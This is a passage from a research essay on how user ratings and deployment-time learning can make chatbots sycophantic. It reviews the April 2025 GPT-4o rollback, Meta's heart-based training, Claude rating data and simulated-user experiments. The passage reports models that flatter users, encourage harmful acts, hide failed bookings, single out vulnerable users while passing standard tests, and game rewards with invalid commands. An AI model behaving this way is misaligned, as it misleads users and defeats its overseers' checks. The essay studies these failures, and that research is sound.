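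*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that chatbots generally push people further toward their own opinions. In the experiment, 1,510 Americans faced decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, and others decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the participant's leaning. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted the opposite.

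The likely reason is that the other 38 percent of considerations were new to people. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became somewhat more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but people still ended up no further apart than if they had not chatted at all. Sycophancy therefore had the kind of effect that Chandra and colleagues predict, but useful information outweighed it. However, three minutes is a short time for a spiral to develop, and an average could hide a few people who were moving the other way.

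Other experiments compare more and less sycophantic chatbots, and this comparison makes sycophancy look worse than a comparison with no chatbot does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot judged themselves more in the right than people who used a non-sycophantic one. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected or neutralized more of novices' mistaken beliefs. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, and the chatbot's sycophancy did not significantly affect how often they did so or how much their confidence changed.

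### What this leaves for the four features

A chatbot's tendency to agree is enough to close a feedback loop over a user's beliefs within a single chat, even if the chatbot stores no notes and isn't optimized to raise a rating. The experiments suggest that most short chats do not spiral, but the transcripts are consistent with some long chats spiraling. So the question for each feature is how much it strengthens a loop that can exist without it.

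In the simulation's terms, training on ratings or on users' reactions could raise π or make it depend on the kind of user. Personalization could let the chatbot validate opinions that the user has not stated in the current chat. The contribution of memory is less obvious. The simulated chatbot remembers nothing between rounds, so a spiral could continue through a hundred separate chats as long as the user still held the belief. In a new chat, a real chatbot loses its own earlier text, the strongest influence Mehta and colleagues found, unless stored notes restore some of it.

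## Do user ratings make agreement a training target?

A chatbot that tends to agree can reinforce a user's beliefs within a single chat. User ratings could strengthen this tendency if users rate agreement more highly and developers train the chatbot to get high ratings. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that collect the ratings.

### From the button to the next release

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of how it uses reactions to chatbot replies. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues turned these reactions into training examples. Each example contains the reply, the message it answered, up to ten earlier turns, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Users give hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, so a model could be right about 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting no heart. The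 researchers raised the share of hearts to 10 percent in their set of a million examples.

A reward model trained on this set estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart. The model pools all users' reactions, and its scores then apply to everyone, including the great majority who never give a heart. In the next stage, which involved no users, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training pushed it toward the one that scored best.

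Employees choose which clicks count, how much weight the resulting score gets beside other scores, which candidate models to test and whether to release one. At OpenAI, engineers test many small training changes separately and combine the promising ones into a candidate, which then goes through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with staff and a small A/B test. In feedback-loop terms, the observation is clicks from many users, the action is every reply the model writes, the objective is the mix of scores employees chose, and the update is a new set of parameters that arrives weeks or months later.

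After the episode described below, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude's users, says that human feedback remains central to training AI assistants, though developers now add artificial examples based on written principles. It treats training on thumbs ratings as a possibility and warns about the incentives this would create.

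### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found such data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

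Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not disclose what that signal measured.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training multiplies the thumbs-up score by a weight w and adds it to the primary score. The honest reply has the higher total when w is below 0.5, and the flattering reply does when w is above 0.5. If another change halves the influence of the primary signal, the threshold drops to 0.25, and weights between 0.25 and 0.5 that used to favor the honest reply now favor the flattering one.

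OpenAI's checks before launch mostly looked good. Automated tests showed nothing alarming, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favorable test results and launched it.

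*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details about that choice. Engineers narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team opened an internal channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

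Users began complaining immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot said the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

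It is uncertain how much of this the ratings caused. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and said that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the OpenAI teams that examined HH reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the system prompt may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a user who goes by Pliny compared the prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe," and the later one instructed it to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. Instructions like the earlier ones make a chatbot follow the user within a chat whatever its training. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, which would have separated these causes.

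The rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of the recent updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already acknowledged were too sycophantic. Training on users' reactions had begun well before April, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT‑4o on which ones they preferred. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization." Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular, so engineers kept using these signals in later updates despite warnings from some colleagues. The thumbs signal in April was therefore added to a model that users' approval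 had already done much to shape.

### Choosing releases by user reaction

Choosing among finished models by how users react to them closes a second feedback loop. Users' reactions are still the observation, but the update is the choice of which model to release. Even if OpenAI had kept every click out of training, HH could still have won the A/B test, and that result would have changed what hundreds of millions of people read.

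Selection is weaker than training because it is limited to candidates engineers have already made, but its effect is still considerable. If five candidates vary randomly in agreeableness and users always prefer the most agreeable, the winner will on average be 1.16 standard deviations more agreeable than the typical candidate. If engineers build the next batch from the winner, the next shift adds to this one. The real effect would be smaller, since agreeableness is only one thing users respond to.

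Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. This was controversial among colleagues who cared about research breakthroughs. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. A spokesperson said the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

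People return to a chatbot because they find it useful, or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused their troubles or resulted from them. Either way, a release process that tracks daily return visits would count these users as successes.

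The pressure continued after the rollback. In August 2025, GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o as the default. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley warned all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a memo linked to the warning set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and wanted the company to pause side projects for eight weeks to improve ChatGPT (Schechner, Jin and Hagey 2025).

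Employees can also decide against what users want. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o on February 13, 2026, although Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day, some of them deeply attached to it. The people most attached to the agreeable model were by then only about 0.1 percent of users, so they would barely affect a metric averaged over everyone.

### Hearts at Meta

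Han and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of how ratings affect a chatbot. They trained three versions of the same model, each with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Even in the aggressive version, hearts made up less than a quarter of the total weight.

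They had chosen hearts partly because hearts correlate with continued use. New users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. These correlations may arise simply because people who like a product are more likely both to rate replies positively and to return.

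Before training, the researchers checked whether their reward model could predict real behavior. The reward model scored answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared each version's average score with the hearts it had received from live users. The correlation was 0.95. With a predictor this accurate, a company can estimate how users will react to a new model before any of them sees it. Han and colleagues suggest blocking the release of models that score badly, alongside separate checks on matters such as factuality and safety. The company would then be selecting models for release without an A/B test, although the loop would still depend on earlier users' hearts.

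None of the ten versions had been trained on hearts, and a good predictor can fail once a model learns to raise the predicted score. In a live test with mixed results, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28 percent more. Per million replies, the baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The smaller gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have written many of them.

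Alongside the gains, the average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and by 16 percent in the aggressive one, and safety scores dropped by similar amounts in both. The paper's summary nevertheless describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which fits the moderate version better than the aggressive one.

The most visible flaw was that the models said goodbye too often. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive version learned to write lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 and 2.8 percent in the other two versions. Both also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the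 baseline.

This habit would be unlikely to keep people chatting. HH had the opposite fault of prolonging conversations, which suggests that what a model learns depends heavily on the kind of approval developers collect. A heart mostly rewards a pleasant ending, while a preference between two replies or a return visit the next day rewards other things.

Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where people talk about themselves and a false belief about a partner or a grievance might come up. But Han and colleagues measured hearts, tone and scores, not how often the chatbot agreed with users or endorsed something false. Their test shows that giving user reactions a modest weight changes a chatbot's behavior in intended and unintended ways, but it doesn't show that this makes the chatbot sycophantic about facts.

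### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Sharma and colleagues studied how user ratings relate to false beliefs. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to read the transcripts to protect users' privacy. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger model scored the rest for "reality distortion potential," the risk that a conversation leaves the user with distorted beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

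Sharma and colleagues found severe potential in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, judging by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" or by actions based on the belief. They regard the second figure as a lower bound, since most people who adopt a false belief do not announce it. Both figures are also approximate because the rating model was imprecise. It came within one level of human judges more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

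Chatbots usually misled people through sycophantic validation, in which the user sought confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on it. They rarely misled people by inventing things. Most of the patterns the researchers identified escalated during the conversation. Some users who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret.

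The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or scripts in ways that conflicted with their own values. These users often regretted what they had done, for instance after sending a message that did not sound like them.

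Ratings can correct harm that users notice. Someone who lost a friend over a message the chatbot drafted knows that something went wrong and can click thumbs-down. But a user who has just become convinced that the neighbors are spying on them believes they have learned something important, and is likely to click thumbs-up. Training on these ratings would discourage the first kind of reply and encourage the second.

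The comparison has weaknesses. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked some other part. Users who leave ratings are unlikely to be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more skeptical answer. The pattern was the same across subject areas, which counts against the explanation that people are more generous when rating personal conversations, where distortion is most common.

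Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model passes such preferences on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to mislead users or take over their decisions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model to pick the best reply from groups of increasing size, since picking from a larger group imitates stronger training. The share of bad replies among the winners stayed roughly level as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the reward model favored bad replies. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, did little to encourage or discourage the behavior.

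That result is evidence that human feedback does not inevitably teach a chatbot to mislead. Raw thumbs ratings were higher for the risky conversations, but scores from a reward model with a broader purpose were not. Still, a neutral reward model won't counteract another part of training that rewards agreement, such as an added thumbs signal. The program that labeled the replies was also inconsistent, so the true effect may differ from the measured one.

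If ratings drive a feedback loop, each model should win more approval for agreeing than the last. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion or related harms did rise over the year, sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase took months, whereas a change of model happens in a day. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Alternatively, the models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining ratings came from personal conversations. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

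### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees?

Experiments can settle questions that company data cannot, because researchers decide who gets the agreeable chatbot. The largest are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Science* in 2026. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, the researchers measured whether people approve of a chatbot agreeing with them and whether that agreement changes them.

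In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either sided with them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and they were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

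Under these conditions, training on approval would favor belief shaping, because the same reply moves the user's opinion and earns the better rating. However, the experiment measured both right after a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts. It also compared agreement with outright disapproval. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

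When people can choose between chatbots, many choose one that agrees with them. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often valued its objectivity.

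A developer who followed this vote would give the sycophantic chatbot to everyone, including the 45 percent who wanted something else. Asking about the quality of the advice instead would have produced no clear winner.

### Tone or belief

One objection is that ratings reward a pleasant manner and have little to do with what users believe. Meta's results support this objection, since the main change Han and colleagues saw after heart training was that the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. A chatbot could say "Wonderful question!" and still explain accurately why a herbal supplement does not prevent migraines.

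In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of chatbot replies separately from their content. Replies were either warm and informal or machine-like, and each kind came in a version that sided with the participant and one that did not. Siding with participants changed how right they felt and raised their ratings of the reply, while warmth had no significant effect on either. People therefore reward agreement in substance, at least on whether they behaved well, so making a chatbot sound less friendly would not remove the incentive to agree with users.

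In the examples Han and colleagues read, users gave hearts for perceived factual correctness as well as tone. Users can only judge correctness by what they already believe or can check, so someone who is sure that a supplement works may reward an answer that confirms it. How often this happens is unknown.

Users can also rate agreement highly without it changing their minds. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, useful information outweighed the flattery, so a model made more agreeable by ratings may still leave many users better informed than if they had used no chatbot.

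### Pooled ratings and the individual user

The other objection is that training on pooled ratings cannot adjust a chatbot's replies when one particular user begins to have doubts. If a user gives a reply a heart in March, that rating joins about 100,000 others in Meta's training set. It can affect the same user only through a later model, on which a single rating has almost no effect.

This is true of a single click, but Meta's reward model takes up to ten earlier turns as input along with each reply, which is enough to distinguish a frightened person who suspects a plot from a student who wants an essay checked. Training could therefore produce the selective behavior that Williams and colleagues obtained with simulated users. In Meta's data, hearts rose most in emotional conversations, which is a milder sign of this behavior, though it could also mean that users welcome cheerfulness most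 in those conversations.

The slow loop, in which many users' ratings train the model, can therefore shape the fast loop inside each chat. After release, the model can follow a person's opinions from one message to the next without further ratings.

The slow loop can amplify itself only if people also reward agreement more after using an agreeable model than they did before. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more after one conversation, which suggests that this could happen. The public reaction to HH suggests the opposite, since many users objected as soon as the flattery became obvious. None of these studies followed the same people from one model to the next, so there is much better evidence that the loop exists than of how strong it is.

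## Does learning from reactions during deployment reward influence over users?

A chatbot that keeps learning from users' reactions during deployment might learn to give replies that please users now, and also replies that make them easier to please later. Whether training rewards making users easier to please depends largely on how far into the future it counts their approval and on how the developer chooses among competing versions of the chatbot.

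### Which kinds of learning are in use

Developers most commonly keep a deployed system learning by retraining it repeatedly, training each new model on a fresh batch of feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which examines how ordinary users could plant information in a model through their ratings alone, notes that many models are retrained this way. The GPT‑4o updates showed that these include consumer chatbots, with weeks or months between releases.

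Continuously updating a model's weights, or parameters, shortens the cycle to hours. The published examples come from Cursor, which makes a programming editor. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Cursor reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions throughout the day, each trained on which suggestions people accepted or rejected. When Cursor announced the method on September 12, 2025, the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The company called its approach unusual, since most other providers trained on fixed datasets or work by paid labelers and released a new model every few months.

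Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can give users a new version every five hours. However, people do not ask a coding model for advice about their personal lives. No comparable public account appears to exist for ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, although a company could update a chatbot this way without announcing it.

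A system can also learn about each user separately without changing the model's weights. It may change its stored notes, its instructions or a list of numbers that represents the user. Consumer chatbots with memory already keep such notes. Systems that score a user's reaction and adjust to that score are still mostly research projects, tested on simulated users or a few volunteers.

Some researchers want systems to learn much more from reactions during deployment. *Position* (2026) argues that developers who largely ignore the reward signals their deployed systems receive are leaving performance "on the table indefinitely".

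### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows when changing a user's belief earns a chatbot more approval. Suppose a user doubts that a herbal supplement prevents migraines and asks a chatbot about it once per session. While in doubt, the user approves an informative reply 60 percent of the time and a reply endorsing the supplement 50 percent of the time. Each endorsement has a 20 percent chance of convincing the user, who from then on approves endorsements 90 percent of the time.

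A chatbot that always informs can expect 0.6 approvals per session. If the chatbot always endorses, the chance that the user still has doubts at session t is 0.8ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected approval in that session is

0.9 − 0.4 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹

This starts at 0.5 and passes 0.6 in the third session. The totals are:

| Sessions | Always informing | Always endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
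| 4 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.21 |

Endorsing overtakes informing at four sessions. A learner that counts only the next reaction would inform this user, because 60 percent is higher than 50, while one that adds up reactions over ten sessions would endorse. The result depends on how persuasive the chatbot is. If each endorsement had only a 2 percent chance of convincing the user, endorsing would take 32 sessions to overtake informing.

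Short-sighted learning offers less protection once some users believe the claim. Suppose convinced users still approve informative replies 60 percent of the time, and the chatbot cannot tell them from doubters. If a quarter of users are convinced, perhaps by friends or by the chatbot's own experiments with different replies, endorsements get 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 = 60 percent approval, the same as informative replies. If more than a quarter are convinced, a learner that counts only the next reaction would endorse the supplement to everyone. It would then convince a fifth of the remaining doubters in each session, even though its objective does not reward convincing them.

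### Learners that change their own users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem in news recommendation before chatbots were in wide use. It considers a system judged by how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The paper's term "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's incoming data caused by the system's own behavior. Such a shift may be welcome. For example, a collision warning is designed to make drivers brake, which prevents the collision it predicted.

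Training a learner only on immediate results is one way to keep it from exploiting such shifts. Influencing users would still raise its score eventually, but its training doesn't capture that later gain. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden, and they showed that an outer process that selects among learners can reveal it again.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains one point in the next round. Cooperation stands for the unwanted behavior, which is making a sacrifice now to change the situation for later gain. A short-sighted agent should always defect, and with ordinary training, agents almost always did.

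The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once. It regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and slightly varies the training settings. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward. But agents that happened to cooperate kept benefiting from their earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the selection step copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

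A chatbot developer could produce the same effect with an A/B test. Suppose one candidate always informs and the other always endorses, with each tested on a separate group of doubtful users. In the toy example, the informing chatbot wins if the trial lasts three sessions, but the endorsing one wins if it lasts ten. The longer trial restores the incentive that short-sighted training had removed, even though longer trials are usually better practice. OpenAI's comparisons of how often users return to different versions are a broadly similar selection process, but the published accounts do not show whether the winning versions also changed what users believed.

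An outer selection process is not always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, counting only immediate rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it rarely changed its behavior, it had usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had produced. The convinced users in the toy example mislead a learner in much the same way, because their approval makes endorsement look immediately rewarding even if earlier endorsements produced that approval.

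The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among several copies of the environment. An agent that makes a sacrifice in one copy moves to another before the benefit arrives, so a competitor receives it. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen under ordinary training in both of the researchers' simple tests, although a population of ten agents with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

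Swapping did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. Showing simulated users an article increased their interest in its topic, and they came back more often the more they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the simulation shows that selection can increase such changes but doesn't measure how changeable real readers are.

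For chatbots, swapping would mean moving users among candidate models so that no model keeps serving the users it has convinced. This would not be enough in the toy example, because a convinced user rewards an endorsement from any chatbot. Persuasion would still benefit whichever endorsing model served the user next, and never an informing one. Swapping is no longer possible after release, when a single model serves everyone.

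### Retraining a chatbot on simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training initially made it behave well in nearly all of their test situations. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, and another language model estimated how satisfied each user would be. The researchers labeled the conversations with the highest estimates thumbs-up and those with the lowest thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels. They continued until approval stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

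In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them and advising them on how to proceed. In the political setting, users liked agreement, and the model came to endorse their views no matter how extreme.

In the booking setting, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

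In the action-advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

Action advice is the closest of the four to the toy example, because the model earned later approval by first changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so training could reward only telling users what they already wanted to hear. When the researchers counted approval over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. Their results are strong evidence that training can teach a model to exploit the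 wishes users already have, but much weaker evidence that it can teach long-term strategies for changing those wishes.

### Two percent of users

Because many people who confide in a chatbot would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with two kinds of users. Some had a short background text implying that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others had a text implying that they made their own decisions, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice. It still did so when the text gave no hint of gullibility and the two groups differed in some other way.

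Standard tests did not detect the problem. When the researchers ran their trained models through published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often matched those from before training. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users showed no difference at all. General-purpose tests are unlikely to include anyone who resembles the targeted users, so they don't trigger the bad behavior.

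Adding safety examples to each round of training did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT‑4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round. They tried four versions of this filter. These often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognize as a fault. In the therapy and political settings, the model learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

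Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good. The training had not included written reasoning, so these justifications had never been directly rewarded.

### Replications and the realism of simulated users

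Williams and colleagues saw the same harmful behavior emerge when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The closest replication by other researchers, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), had more mixed results. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out booking. Half of the users in each setting were gameable.

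Models again learned to exploit gameable users, but larger models did less harm in the therapy setting and more in the other two. The therapy instructions present the model as a therapist and describe the gameable user as vulnerable, and larger models responded to these cues more cautiously. In the action-advice setting, the model is a general assistant and must infer from the user's writing style that they want validation, which larger models do better. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the action-advice model a therapist's role and a description of the user, and removed the differences in writing style, the results resembled those of the therapy setting. Most consumer chatbots are general assistants, so the action-advice result is probably more relevant to them.

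The training method also seems to matter, contrary to what Williams and colleagues had expected. They collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best-received and the ten worst-received, so even a rare harmful reply could enter training if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from what it already tended to write. Safety training gave some protection under this second method. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited therapy users heavily, while safety-trained models of that size did so little or not at all. Users also rewarded other behavior, such as asking them a question, so a model could win approval without doing harm.

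Predicting which models will become exploitative remains hard. Three models from the same family showed no measurable exploitation in the therapy setting at the start of training, but one ended up more exploitative than two smaller models. Of seven safety tests, only a sycophancy test was a useful predictor, and it worked well only in the action-advice setting.

The main weakness of all this evidence is that the users were language models. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that a study can reach invalid conclusions if its simulated users don't behave like people. Repeating an experiment with a different simulator may not help much, because simulators from different model families may share the same biases (*MIMESIS*, 2026). In the replication, a second language model often disagreed with the first about how satisfied a user would be.

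Williams and colleagues respond that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. Such users probably exist, since Claude users gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. But the minority in the simulation rewarded harm consistently and could be identified from a short text. Real people rate few replies, and rate them inconsistently, so a model would need far more data to find the same pattern. A large chatbot company has far more data, but no published experiment has tested whether it is enough.

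### Evidence from deployed systems

Cursor's Composer learns from its users' reactions, and those reactions have improved. In A/B tests, programmers kept its edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The developers originally discarded examples with an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

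They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get something done will object. That is plausible for code, which fails visibly, but less so for false beliefs, which users seldom notice in themselves.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows more clearly how much depends on what users can see. In its simulations, a small model worked as an agent by day and trained every night on the task attempts that seemed to have gone well, in some cases for a simulated year. In one version, a separate model judged each attempt from the user's reaction. In customer-service tasks, where customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, this judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Because the customers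 were polite and could not check the work, the agent did not have to deceive them to be thanked.

The results were better in a shopping simulation, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. For two weeks, a judge that first checked whether the user had given any clear verdict kept four of five models close to the performance of models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of examples, since the judge was strict and nearly everything it selected was correct. A question about migraines or a suspicious neighbor is more like the customer-service tasks, because the user often cannot tell whether the answer was right.

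Feedback may cause problems even when no user rewards anything harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can gradually become misaligned through repeated training on its own benign outputs. Its experiments include simulated users who only praise the model's explanations and readily accept its refusals.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a well-being chatbot trained with real users. Its developers combined several kinds of observed behavior into one objective that emphasized lasting outcomes. They counted signs of therapeutic progress as well as signs of a relationship with the chatbot, so that training would not reward retention alone. They also looked for reward hacking before deployment and would have stopped the experiment if distress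 or complaints had risen. Such a system is meant to change its users, much as a therapist is. The developers acknowledge that the same method could be used to maximize engagement. The only difference between treatment and manipulation would then be the choice of objective.

### Learning from the next message

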